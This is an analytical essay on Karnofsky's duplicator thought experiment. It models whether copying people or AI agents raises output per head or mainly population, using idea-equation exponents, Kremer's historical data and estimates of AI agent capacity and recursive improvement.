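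None of these tests measures λ for research, because writing a metaphor about time is different from making a discovery. Evidence from real work is more limited but points in a similar direction. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on first attempts. If a model stops at its first attempt, another run of the same model will often produce a similar result.

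### Specialising and dividing the work

Karnofsky responds to the worry about repetition by arguing that copies needn't stay the same, since copies of Doudna and Beyoncé could specialise, lead different lives and collaborate. Runs of a language model usually start from the same state, so the tests above resemble tests of people copied within the past hour, whereas copies of a person would have years to diverge.

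The copies would take time to diverge, though, because a copy of Doudna who enters a new field starts as a beginner. If skill at choosing problems comes more from temperament than experience, the copies would also share the original's strengths and weaknesses in it. Specialising probably raises λ, but a thousand copies of Doudna would probably still be less varied than a thousand unrelated scientists of the same ability.

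However, copies can work together more easily than unrelated scientists. Kenny (2023), in *The Ultimate Resource is Peaking*, argues that reaching the frontier of knowledge now takes more learning than one person can manage, so innovators have to collaborate, and the effort of collaborating reduces how much each of them produces. Copies begin with the same vocabulary, the same half-finished thoughts and the same opinion of which results to trust. One copy could hand over an experiment to another in a few words, while a colleague from another laboratory would need a week of explanation. Copies will lose some of this common ground as they specialise, so more varied teams will be harder to run.

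Copying also saves learning time. Bloom and colleagues cite research by Ben Jones, which found that inventors' age at their first patent had risen and that research teams had grown. Part of the measured β may therefore reflect the longer time each new scientist must spend catching up before adding anything. With a duplicator, one person would catch up and all later copies would already know the material. If catching up does account for part of β, then β would be lower for copies than it has been for humanity so far, and a thousandfold population would bring more than tenfold technology. Nobody can estimate how much more from the historical data, because every researcher in it had to learn the material individually.

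### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof, found by many copies of one AI model, that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down under extreme conditions. Whether they can was one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. According to Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 OpenAI agents found the proof within 88 hours. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the agents all ran on the same unreleased model and that OpenAI's mathematicians directed them.

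If every agent worked throughout, they put in 880,000 hours in total, or a century of continuous work. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI heard of the progress Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had made, then adopted the method they were already using. Scientific American also reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied the rumours about the proof's origins.

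The case is good evidence that thousands of copies of one mind can solve a problem that everyone else had failed to solve. It is weaker evidence about λ, because it doesn't show how long 1,000 agents would have taken. If they would have taken 880 hours, then ten times as many agents worked ten times as fast, and λ was 1. If they would have taken 100 hours, the other 9,000 agents added very little, and λ was close to 0.

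Mathematics also suits large numbers of copies unusually well. A computer can check a finished proof, so if 10,000 agents try to prove a theorem, 9,999 can fail without doing any harm. By contrast, if a thousand copies of a drug researcher each propose a different molecule, somebody still has to test them all.

### Whether numbers can replace quality

The idea equation counts all researchers equally. Economists often adjust for talent by weighting the count. Bloom and colleagues, for example, divide spending by wages, so a researcher paid twice the usual wage counts as two. With this weighting, each copy of someone five times as productive as the average researcher counts as five average researchers. If λ/β is one third, replacing every researcher with someone five times as productive would raise technology by a factor of about 1.7 in the long run.

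Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, disputes the idea that more researchers can always make up for less talent. If talent only multiplied how much each researcher contributes, then enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible because research consists of many different tasks, and adding people who can do only the easy ones leaves the hard ones undone.

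The strength of the objection depends on whether a novice has any chance at all. Suppose Radford makes a certain kind of discovery once a year, and each student has a one-in-a-million chance of making it in a year. A million students would then have about a 63% chance of making it at least once. If each student's chance is zero, even a billion students would never make it. The successful student's idea must also reach someone who can recognise it among a million others. At this stage, Epoch AI's models struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work.

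The students could learn, and after ten years some of them might be as good as Radford. That makes the objection weaker for ordinary populations, where more students eventually means more outstanding researchers. It stays strong for copies, because a thousand copies of a mediocre researcher all have the same talent as the original.

The objection is therefore a reason to use the duplicator on the best people. Their advantage in research may be much larger than the five- or tenfold that counts of output suggest, if no one else would have made some of their discoveries for decades. A thousand copies of Radford could also work on a thousand problems that no crowd of novices could solve.

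But choosing better people is not enough to keep technology growing. Jones concludes that a fixed number of researchers probably could not sustain growth by becoming ever more skilled. Education can make a researcher only so much more productive, because people cannot spend more than their whole lives in school, and Jones finds essentially no evidence that each generation learns faster in proportion to what its parents knew. Copying the best people has the same limit, so a society must keep making more copies to maintain its rate of progress.

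## How copies improve the duplicator

If progress depends on making ever more copies, the price of a copy matters a great deal. The copies can lower that price, because some of their ideas will be about the duplicator. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky said the explosion would not happen if running one automated scientist for a year cost as much as the entire world economy. Once a society can afford to run many of them, he expected them to "further bring the cost down", so the society could run even more.

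### Four ways to improve the machine

Copies could make copying or upkeep cheaper, speed things up, or make copies better at their work. In Karnofsky's numerical example, a copy costs 10 units, and each person or copy makes one unit a year. If upkeep also took half a unit a year, a copy would have half a unit left each year and would repay its cost in 20 years.

| Improvement | Copy makes per year | Copy uses per year | Years to repay its price |
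|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Copying cost halves | 1 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Upkeep halves | 1 | 0.25 | 13.3 |
| Copy runs twice as fast | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Copy works twice as well | 2 | 0.5 | 6.7 |

Cheaper copying and upkeep leave each copy's output at one unit. They mainly increase the population, and raise output per head only later, if the extra people have ideas. They could even lower average output at first, because a copy who makes 0.4 units a year is not worth keeping when upkeep is 0.5 units a year, but becomes worth keeping when upkeep falls to 0.25.

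A copy who works twice as well raises output per head directly, and nobody has to support an extra person.

Speed is harder to classify. A machine that makes a copy in an hour instead of a week only adds the same people sooner. But copies that run on computers could also think faster, perhaps thousands or millions of times faster, according to Cold Takes. Suppose 100 copies running at ten times human speed join the original 100 people. Together they make 1,100 units a year. If we count heads, population has doubled and output per head has risen from 1 to 5.5, so even the strong reading holds. If we count the time people live through, the 200 of them live 1,100 person-years each calendar year. Population has then risen 11-fold, output per person-year is still 1, and even the weak reading fails.

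Both ways of counting are defensible, but they can't be mixed. Counting heads also gives odd results when copies run slowly. Karnofsky imagines temporary digital people who finish a task and then retire to a pleasant virtual life, running very slowly to save money. A million of them at a thousandth of normal speed would add a million to the head count, but only 1,000 years of experience per calendar year.

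### Finding a better copy by trial

Digital people could also improve by trial and error. In Karnofsky's version, they copy themselves hundreds of times, have the copies try different approaches to a problem or skill, keep only the most successful one and copy it many times. As with Romer's disk-drive design, society has to find the winner's state of mind only once, and every later copy can start from it.

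The gain depends on how much the copies differ after the trial. If their productivity follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10%, the best of 10 copies will be about 15% better than the average copy, the best of 100 about 25% better, and the best of 1,000 about 32% better. Each tenfold increase in the number of copies adds less than the one before. Repeating the trial works better, since three rounds of 100 copies would nearly double productivity if the copies kept varying by as much in every round. They might vary less in later rounds, because people who practise a skill eventually stop improving. Copying the winner would also not reproduce whatever part of the lead came from luck.

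Trials with biological copies would also be expensive. At 10 units each, 100 copies cost 1,000 units, which is everything the original 100 people make in ten years, and the 99 copies not chosen would need support for the rest of their lives. A 25% improvement would justify that expense only if society planned to make very many copies of the winner. Digital copies that were not chosen could retire and run slowly. Digital trials could also finish sooner, since three years of practice would take about a day at a thousand times normal speed.

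AI developers already use a similar method, although it adjusts one model rather than choosing among copies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how models attempt a task and learn from whether they succeed. This has worked in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check an answer quickly.

### Fast minds against many minds

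Given enough computing power, a society of digital people could run more minds or run a few minds faster. One reader of Karnofsky's essay argued that running a few fast minds would usually be the better choice. A thousand people who share a problem must each learn about it, divide it up and keep one another informed, while one person running a thousand times as fast learns about it once and has nobody to inform. The reader concluded that each data centre would run a handful of very fast minds, and that the world would never be crowded with copies.

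Suppose a problem takes one month to learn and another 1,000 months to solve at normal speed. A mind running 1,000 times faster finishes in about a month. A thousand minds at normal speed must each spend one month learning the problem and one month solving their share of it. They take about twice as long and use almost twice as much thinking time, even if they never need to talk to each other.

Another reader replied that processors become less efficient as they run faster, so a thousandfold speed-up would raise the cost much more than a thousandfold. If an hour of fast thinking costs three times as much as an hour of ordinary thinking, the fast mind's work costs as much as about 3,000 months of ordinary thinking, compared with 2,000 for the thousand slower minds. This reader suggested having one fast mind learn the problem and then copying it onto many slower, cheaper processors. The learning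 would cost as much as three ordinary months and the copies would work for 1,000 months between them, for a total of 1,003. The job would still take only slightly more than a month.

This seems to answer most of the objection about learning, but it does not help with steps that have to happen in order. If a tenth of the work cannot be divided, a thousand minds can finish at most ten times as fast as one, while a faster mind speeds up every step. A faster mind also avoids some duplicated effort. With an overlap exponent of 0.5, a hundred minds find ten times as many ideas a year as one mind. A single mind running a hundred times as fast might find nearly a hundred times as many, because it remembers what it has already tried. It would still miss any approach that the copied person would never consider.

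Nobody knows how fast a simulated brain could run. A third reader pointed out that neurons constantly exchange signals, so beyond a certain speed the processors might spend most of their time waiting for data from one another. The reader who had proposed a handful of fast minds became less sure after learning how many processing units existing hardware already runs in parallel. A mixture of speeds seems more likely than either extreme. Karnofsky notes that digital people could also change speed during a project, so a team that had fallen behind could still deliver its part on time.

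### How long one turn of the loop takes

Copying skips the two decades it takes a child to become a worker, but the feedback loop also requires somebody to find an idea and put it to use, and society to save enough output to buy the next copy. Without any improvements, the copy in the table takes 20 years to earn the price of another, about as long as a child takes to grow up. If the price fell from 10 units to half a unit, it would take one year. Over 20 years, a population of copies that spent everything it could spare on more copies would double once at the original price. At the lower price, it would double 20 times, to about a million times its original size, if land, energy and everything else kept up.

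In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses "generation time" to mean the time a feedback loop takes to complete one cycle. The term comes from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. The paper is about AI systems that help build better AI systems, but its mathematics applies to any feedback loop of this kind.

Many growth models have no generation time, because they treat every improvement as feeding back instantly. Suppose technology (A) starts at 1 and grows at a yearly rate of A². The solution is

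A = 1 / (1 − t),

where t is the time in years. A reaches 2 after half a year, 10 after nine tenths of a year, and 1,000 with less than nine hours of the year left. On a graph, the curve climbs towards a vertical line at the end of the first year, which mathematicians call a vertical asymptote. A passes every finite level before that date.

Now suppose improvements arrive only once a year, and each adds A² to the existing level:

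| Years | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 6 | 42 | 1,806 | 3,263,442 |

A doubles in the first year, triples in the second and grows sevenfold in the third. Because the multiple keeps rising, A eventually overtakes any exponential, which multiplies by the same amount every year. But A never reaches a vertical asymptote, because by any given date the loop has completed a finite number of turns, each adding a finite amount. This holds whether the shortest possible turn takes a month or a second.

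To reach a vertical asymptote, the turns themselves have to become shorter without limit. Ord illustrates this with an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AI researchers do all the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of computer speed takes them two years. The researchers run on those computers, so they now think twice as fast and make the next doubling in one year. The one after that takes half a year, and so on:

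2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, and computing speed is infinite at the end of them. The schedule becomes absurd even at finite speeds, because the eleventh doubling would have to take about 17 hours and the twenty-first about a minute, including the time to manufacture the new chips.

Ord proves that a loop with separate turns has a vertical asymptote if and only if the lengths of the turns add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. The gains don't have to grow. Adding one unit per turn is enough if the turns shorten fast enough. Turns that last a year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on don't, because their total length has no limit, so that loop would never reach an asymptote however large the gains were.

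Suppose no turn in Solomonoff's example can take less than a month. The first five doublings would take just under four years, as before. After that, computing speed would double every month, or grow about 4,000-fold a year, but the growth rate would stop rising. Ord expects something like this in practice, with growth accelerating while turns get shorter, settling into a fast exponential when they can't get any shorter, and leveling off as the technology approaches its limits.

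Ord estimates that one turn of the loop in AI takes decades for a new way of printing chips, months for a better way of training a model, and seconds for a better "scaffold", the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out tasks. The shortest loops are the least powerful, because a model that keeps rewriting its own scaffold is still the same model.

This also makes an explosion hard to recognise from early data. If a technology grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, people might extrapolate to a vertical asymptote. Ord shows that growth rates could keep rising by ten percentage points a month forever without producing one. Change could still be enormous without an asymptote, since a constant tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of progress into every year.

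### How many copies of an AI model can run

A developer trains an AI model once, at great expense, and can then run as many copies as its chips allow. In the interview, Karnofsky gave the example of AlphaGo, an AI system that became very good at Go after playing an enormous number of games against itself. The computing power used for that practice could then run a very large number of copies of the trained system.

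The number of copies depends mainly on how many chips there are and how much computing power each copy needs. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens a day would match the work of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues put the plausible range at 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would need about as much computing power to run as current models.

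Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. The raw computing power of the world's AI chips grew only 2.6-fold in that time. The estimate for agents is higher because it uses an index that also counts memory and communication between chips (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Running a model involves moving a lot of data, so a chip with faster memory can run more copies even if it calculates no faster. At a growth rate of 4.6-fold a year, the number of copies of a given model that the world could run doubles every five and a half months.

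*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) looks further ahead. It estimates how many chips could be made from projected 2025–2027 shipments of the specialised memory that limits chip production, then multiplies by the number of agents each chip can run. Working day and night, agents using the most capable models could put in as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. If the same chips ran a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, they could support 1.9 billion agents, with the working hours of 8 billion employees. Using the most capable models therefore reduces the number of copies more than tenfold.

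Li and Bye warn that the supply of agents could outrun demand for their work and leave a glut. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found instead that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

More efficient software also increases the number of copies that can be run. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of running a model that reaches a given test score has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. If the price fell ninefold a year, a constant budget could run 100 times as many copies after about two years. If it fell 900-fold a year, that would take about eight months. The US researcher population took seven decades to grow that much. Multiplying these figures by the growth in chip capacity would count some hardware improvements twice, because better hardware accounts for part of the fall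 in price.

Training has become more efficient too. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that better software alone halves the computing power needed to train a model to a given level about every 4.5 months, which cuts it more than sixfold in a year. Some of these savings appear only when developers train very large models. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at that scale but relatively small ones in small models, so a developer whose computing budget stopped growing might see slower progress than past figures suggest.

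### What AI has done for its own running costs

Companies could have achieved much of this growth by spending more and hiring more engineers. The duplicator's loop exists in AI only if the copies make some of the improvements themselves. Ord lists examples going back a decade, including an AI system from 2016 that found better methods for training neural networks and one from 2022 that designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the main calculation that AI models perform.

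AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in 2025, improved Google's own systems, according to the company's measurements. It found a better way to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. AlphaEvolve itself ran on Google's Gemini models, and it sped up an important part of Gemini's training by 23%. That part is only a small share of the work, so total training time fell by 1%. It also simplified a circuit in one of Google's AI chips.

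Through these gains, copies improve the system that produces them, but the gains are small. The world's capacity to run agents, growing 4.6-fold a year, rises by 0.7% in less than two days. Cutting a three-month training run by 1% saves less than a day. However, the gains apply to a very large amount of computing, and once engineers have adopted an improvement, reusing it costs almost nothing.

Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI systems rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. This rise does not translate directly into lower costs, because human programmers might have made the same improvements later.

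The generation time depends on what the copies are improving. Developers can almost immediately adopt a more efficient way of running a model, which lets the same chips run more copies. A better model may need a new training run, which can take three months or more, although developers can shorten the wait by improving an existing model. Better chips typically take years because they depend on factories and construction.

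## Which rises more when the whole loop runs

Cheaper copying mainly adds people, while new ideas raise how much each person can produce. In the full loop each increases the other, so the strong reading depends on whether population or output per person multiplies faster. A footnote to the duplicator essay gives a small example that can be followed year by year.

### A hundred people and five ideas

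In Karnofsky's example, 100 people make 100 units a year. Making one more copy takes 10 units, so the first year's output is enough for ten copies. The 100 people also have five ideas, which raise productivity by 5%. In the second year, 110 people make 1.05 units each, and Karnofsky adds another 5% for that year's ideas.

If 100 people have five ideas, though, 110 people should have five and a half. The table below therefore lets the number of ideas grow with headcount. It is a new calculation from the same starting values, not Karnofsky's spreadsheet.

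| Year | Population multiple | Productivity multiple | Output multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 8.4 |
| 15 | 17 | 9.1 | 158 |
| 17 | 89 | 45 | about 4,040 |

A year later, output is 122,000 times its original level, and in year 26 the population is a number with more than 360 digits. Karnofsky's spreadsheet also ended in error messages, because the numbers grew too large for Google Sheets. A second version, with simple exponential population growth, ran for about 1,000 years without that problem.

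Output per head rises because making a copy takes ten units, so the population can't immediately grow enough to use up all the output the ideas add. It didn't rise in the essay's harvest drawings, where every extra unit of food supported one more person straight away.

But productivity rises only about half as much as population, and the reason is simple. Let m be the population multiple, and let p and i be the growth rates of population and productivity in the first year, 10% and 5%. Each year,

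gain in m = p × A × m

gain in A = i × A × m.

The first line holds because output, A × m, pays for the copies. The second holds because m times as many people have m times as many ideas, and each idea raises A by a percentage of its current level. Both gains contain the same product, so the gain in A is always i/p times the gain in m. Adding up all the years,

productivity multiple = 1 + (i/p)(m − 1).

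When i/p is one half, population grows 89-fold while productivity grows 45-fold. The weak reading holds as soon as there is one copy, but the strong reading fails in every year because it requires i to be larger than p.

p depends partly on the price of a copy. If a copy cost 20 units, p would be 5%, and population and productivity would rise by the same factor. At 40 units, p would be 2.5%, and productivity would have grown 19-fold by the time the population had grown tenfold. The literal claim would then be true because the duplicator was expensive. The population would also take about twice as long to grow tenfold as in Karnofsky's example.

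These formulas don't depend on how often people buy copies, although the dates do. If copying and invention ran continuously, with none of the delays that Ord emphasises, this economy would reach infinity in just under 14 years. Until then, productivity would still gain half as much as population.

### When ideas get harder to find

The example favors productivity in one respect, because it assumes that ideas never become harder to find. In the idea equation, the overlap exponent λ is 1 and the difficulty exponent β is 0. For the US economy, β is probably about 3.

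Suppose society spends a fixed share of its output on copies, each at a constant price. The number of copies it can buy per existing person is then proportional to output per head, which is A. So

growth rate of N = k × A

growth rate of A = δ × N^λ / A^β,

where k is the share of output spent on copies divided by the price of a copy. Divide the second line by the first to compare the two growth rates:

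(growth rate of A) / (growth rate of N) = (δ/k) × N^λ / A^(1 + β).

If technology is growing unusually fast compared with population, A^(1 + β) on the bottom of the fraction outgrows N^λ on the top, and the ratio falls. If technology is growing unusually slowly, the ratio rises. It therefore settles at a constant value. Once it has, N^λ and A^(1 + β) must be rising by the same factor, so that

A rises in proportion to N^(λ/(1 + β)).

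With λ at 1 and β at 3, the exponent is one quarter, so a thousandfold increase in population raises productivity about 5.6-fold and output about 5,600-fold. If growth starts at Karnofsky's rates, the first thousandfold increase raises productivity slightly more, 6.7-fold, because productivity starts out growing half as fast as population and only gradually slows to a quarter as fast. Each later thousandfold increase raises productivity 5.6-fold.

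The same values of λ and β gave a tenfold rise when society made all its copies at once and then waited for research to catch up. In the full loop, society keeps making copies, and every improvement in technology speeds up the copying, so the population moves ahead of research again.

For the strong reading to hold in the long run, the exponent must be greater than 1, which means that

β < λ − 1.

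If researchers duplicate some of one another's work, λ is below 1, so β would have to be negative. Past ideas would have to make further percentage gains easier, by enough to outweigh the duplication. If λ were 0.5, for example, β would have to be below −0.5, and after the technology level doubled, a fixed group of researchers would make percentage gains more than 1.4 times as fast.

A high starting growth rate for productivity does not keep the claim true for long either. With the expensive duplicator, where copies cost 40 units, productivity at first grows twice as fast as population. The strong reading then holds at every population size if β is 0, but if β is 3 it fails once the population has grown by about half.

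### What history suggests about the exponents

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) contains the closest published model to this loop, covering the very long run. In its simplest version, each person has the same chance of inventing something, so technology grows at a rate proportional to population. Technology in turn limits how large the population can be. A population twice as large should therefore grow twice as fast in percentage terms.

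Kremer compared this prediction with population estimates going back to one million BC. In AD 1 there were about 170 million people, and the population was growing by less than 0.06% a year. In 1960 there were 3 billion, and it was growing by 2% a year. The growth rate was roughly proportional to population over most of the record, although the early figures are rough and the pattern broke down once richer people began having fewer children. Kremer also found that among societies with no technological contact, those that started with more people had advanced faster. This is useful additional evidence because a trend in world population alone could have had some other cause.

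In the notation used here, Kremer's preferred exponents are λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6. A λ above 1 means that people in a larger population have more ideas each, perhaps because they meet more often and specialise more. With these values, which are very favourable to productivity, a thousandfold rise in population would raise productivity about 178-fold in the loop. The strong reading would still fail, because it requires β to be below 0.2 when λ is 1.2.

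Kremer also rules out a negative β, which the strong reading requires if λ is 1. With a negative β, technology's growth rate would rise at an increasing pace even if the population stayed constant. Growth in income per head rose from 0.5% to 2% a year over the nineteenth century, but it did not rise by another 1.5 percentage points over the twentieth, as a negative β would require.

The exponents are less secure. Kremer assumed that modern technology grows by 2% a year while population grows by 1%, and concluded that λ is twice β. Bloom and colleagues instead counted research effort, which grew much faster than population, and their figures put λ at about a third of β. That ratio fits modern research better but fits the distant past poorly. If land received a third of output, as Kremer assumed for early economies, a β of 3 and a λ of 1 imply that population growth should not have accelerated.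 Perhaps ideas were easier to find then, or land mattered less than Kremer allowed. With either set of exponents, population rises more than productivity.

### Why growth can explode without satisfying the strong reading

The loop accelerates even with a β of 3, although the difficulty of finding ideas strongly holds technology back. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why. It measures the strength of a feedback loop by multiplying the percentage responses along it. If the total strength of the feedback is exactly 1, growth continues at a constant rate. Above 1, growth keeps getting faster with no added outside input.

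In the duplicator economy, 1% more people make 1% more output, which buys 1% more copies. With technology frozen, this loop has a strength of exactly 1, and Karnofsky's population would grow by 10% a year forever. Any additional positive feedback, however weak, makes growth accelerate, and new ideas provide some even when they are very hard to find. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find something similar in a model with several research sectors, where feedback through technology and feedback through the economy can together overcome diminishing returns.

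So we can infer little about the strong reading from explosive growth. When β is 3, the population's growth rate rises 5.6-fold each time the population grows a thousandfold. Total output grows extremely fast, but most of that increase comes from having more people.

The historical case for explosive growth has the same limitation. Davidson (2021) points out in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, the report Karnofsky relies on, that growth in world output first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BC, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. These figures are for total output, and the number of people sharing that output rose about 400-fold between 10,000 BC and 1900, according to Kremer's data.

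### When the copies improve the duplicator

So far the price of a copy has stayed the same while everything else improved. Suppose instead that better technology lowers the price, making it proportional to A^(−γ), where A is the technology level. If γ (gamma) is 1, doubling A halves the price.

The same output now buys more copies, and the population's growth rate becomes k × A^(1 + γ). Comparing the two growth rates as before, A rises in proportion to

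N^(λ/(1 + β + γ)).

A better duplicator makes the exponent smaller. With γ = 1, λ = 1 and β = 3, a thousandfold increase in population brings only a fourfold increase in productivity, down from 5.6-fold.

In Karnofsky's example, population and productivity both rise sooner if the price of a copy falls as technology improves. If the price starts at ten units, with γ at 1 and ideas as easy to find as before, the population reaches 94 times its original size in year 13. With a constant price, it reaches 89 times in year 17. Productivity has risen 12-fold by year 13, more than it rises by year 15 with a constant price. But when the population is about 90 times its original size, productivity is 12 times its original level with the falling price, compared with 45 times with the constant price.

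The price of a copy could also rise. If making one always took ten years of somebody's work, however advanced the technology, its price in goods would rise as workers became more productive. That corresponds to a γ of −1. Raising children is a bit like this, since much of what it takes is the parents' time.

| What happens to the price of a copy when technology doubles | γ | Productivity after a thousandfold rise in population |
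|---|---|---|
| It doubles | −1 | 10 times |
| It stays the same | 0 | 5.6 times |
| It halves | 1 | 4 times |
| It falls to an eighth | 3 | 2.7 times |

Ideas about copying therefore make productivity surge earlier, but they also make the literal claim harder to satisfy.

For AI, γ could be very large. Chan and colleagues cited estimates that the price of running a model with a given test score falls at least ninefold a year, while technology across the US economy has improved by about 1.5% a year. Taken at face value, those rates imply a γ of about 150, and a thousandfold rise in the number of copies would then bring a productivity gain of less than 5%. This figure for γ is too high, because people working directly on AI caused much of the fall in price, but the formula attributes all of it to general technological progress. Still, it suggests that the number of copies could grow much faster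 than what each person or copy produces.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, describe a case where copying alone is enough for explosive growth. They estimated that hardware able to do as much computation as a human brain would cost about $15,000. That is roughly seven weeks of an average American worker's output, compared with ten years' output in Karnofsky's example. In their model, if AI workers at that price were as good as human ones, an economy that saved a fifth of its output could grow by 30% a year without any new ideas.

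However, the model implies that output per worker, counting the AI workers, would fall by about 70% while total output exploded, so even the weak reading would fail. When workers are that cheap, it is most profitable to buy many of them and relatively little other equipment. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula implies about $6,400 of equipment per worker, down from about $390,000 in the US economy they used as a starting point. Software workers may need much less equipment than human ones, in which case output per worker would fall less.

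### Starting with the best people

Everyone in these calculations is equally productive. If society copies only its most productive people, selection adds a second source of productivity, which is largest when the loop has hardly started.

Suppose each copy is q times as productive as the average original, at research as well as at making goods. Better workers pay for more copies and better researchers find more ideas, and with λ at 1 the two effects cancel. The relation between technology and population is therefore unchanged, and output per head is the technology multiple times the selection effect, q − (q − 1)/m. With q at 5, β at 3 and Karnofsky's starting growth rates:

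| Population multiple | From selection | From technology | Output per head | Strong reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.3 | 3.9 | holds |
| 4 | 4 | 1.6 | 6.5 | holds |
| 9 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 9.3 | holds narrowly |
| 10 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 9.6 | fails |
| 100 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 18.6 | fails |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 33 | fails |

Selection alone satisfied the strong reading only until the population had quadrupled. With the loop also running, the strong reading holds until the population is a little over nine times its original size. If q were 10, it would hold until the population was about 26 times its original size. In either case, population has risen more than productivity from then on.

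The exception is when ideas never get harder to find. With β at 0, productivity and population eventually rise in a fixed proportion, so a one-off gain from selection can permanently change which rises more. In Karnofsky's economy, copying people who are more than twice as productive as average would make the literal claim true at any population size. The difficulty exponent therefore matters more than the quality of the people copied. A q of 5 is easy to defend, but a β of 0 for the whole economy would contradict nearly a century of American data.

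### How the assumptions affect the result

These results assume that output is proportional to population, that copies need no upkeep, and that the duplicator can immediately deliver as many copies as society can pay for.

The first assumption favours productivity. If the supply of land or energy doesn't keep up, doubling the population less than doubles output. Suppose output is A × N^a, with a below 1. In the loop, output per head then keeps rising only if

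λ/β + a > 1.

Erdil and Besiroglu derive this same condition for explosive growth. The match makes sense because the number of copies each person can pay for depends on output per head, so population growth speeds up exactly when output per head rises. They estimate λ/β at 0.32, so a could be as low as 0.68. With a at 0.9 and β at 3, a thousandfold increase in population would raise output per head only 3.3-fold.

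The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that such forecasts are fragile, because if a is even slightly below 1, diminishing returns eventually bring growth back to ordinary rates. This is correct if copying alone drives growth. If the copies also improve technology, growth can still explode despite some diminishing returns, though heavy dependence on fixed resources could easily make those returns too strong.

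Karnofsky's economy spends all its output on copies and none on upkeep, which favours population growth over productivity growth. If it spent half its output on food and housing, p would fall from 10% to 5%, and population and productivity would rise equally. If ideas get harder to find, spending less on copies gives productivity a one-time advantage at any given population but doesn't change the long-run exponent. Upkeep also reduces what people have left over, so a rise in output per head is not the same as a rise in living standards.

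Instant copying also favours population over productivity. Erdil and Besiroglu found that, in a simple model without new ideas, delays slow growth but do not stop it. Growth of 30% a year would fall to about 19% if investments typically took a little over three years to respond to new savings. A limit on the speed of copying would affect the balance more. Kremer shows that income per head rises faster once population can't grow fast enough to keep up with technology. If the duplicator could increase the population by at most 20% a year, population growth would eventually settle at that rate while research caught up, and the exponent would rise from λ/(1 + β) to λ/β. A thousandfold increase in population would then raise productivity tenfold.

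## When the gains are spent on more copies

When copying is slow, research has time to catch up with the population, and output per head rises. When copying is extremely quick and cheap, people keep making copies as long as one more produces more than it uses. If the copies also need something in fixed supply, such as land, output per head settles at a level that better technology cannot raise, because the gains go into extra people.

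### Copying until the last copy earns only its upkeep

Suppose the amount of land is fixed, and let s be the share of output that landowners receive as rent. Output is then

Y = A × N^(1 − s).

This is the earlier formula for an economy short of land or energy, with 1 − s in place of the exponent a. If s is one third, 1% more people produce only about two thirds of 1% more output, because everyone has less land to work with. One more person therefore adds two thirds of what the average person makes. In general,

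output added by the last person = (1 − s) × Y/N.

Let w be a copy's upkeep for a year, including an instalment on the price of making it. Copying pays until the last copy adds no more than w. At that point (1 − s) × Y/N = w, so

Y/N = w / (1 − s).

The result does not depend on the technology level, A. Better technology raises the output that the last copy adds, so further copies become worthwhile, and people make them until crowding cancels the gain. In the same way, once copies greatly outnumber originals, copying people who are five times as productive leads to more copies but the same output per head.

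In the usual example, 100 people make 100 units, land's share of output is one third, and each person's upkeep is half a unit. The last person adds 0.67 units, more than their upkeep, so another copy would produce a surplus.

| | Population | Total output | Output per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before copying | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| After copying | 237 | 178 | 0.75 |
| After copying, if technology doubles | 1,896 | 1,422 | 0.75 |
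| After copying, if upkeep halves instead | 1,896 | 711 | 0.375 |

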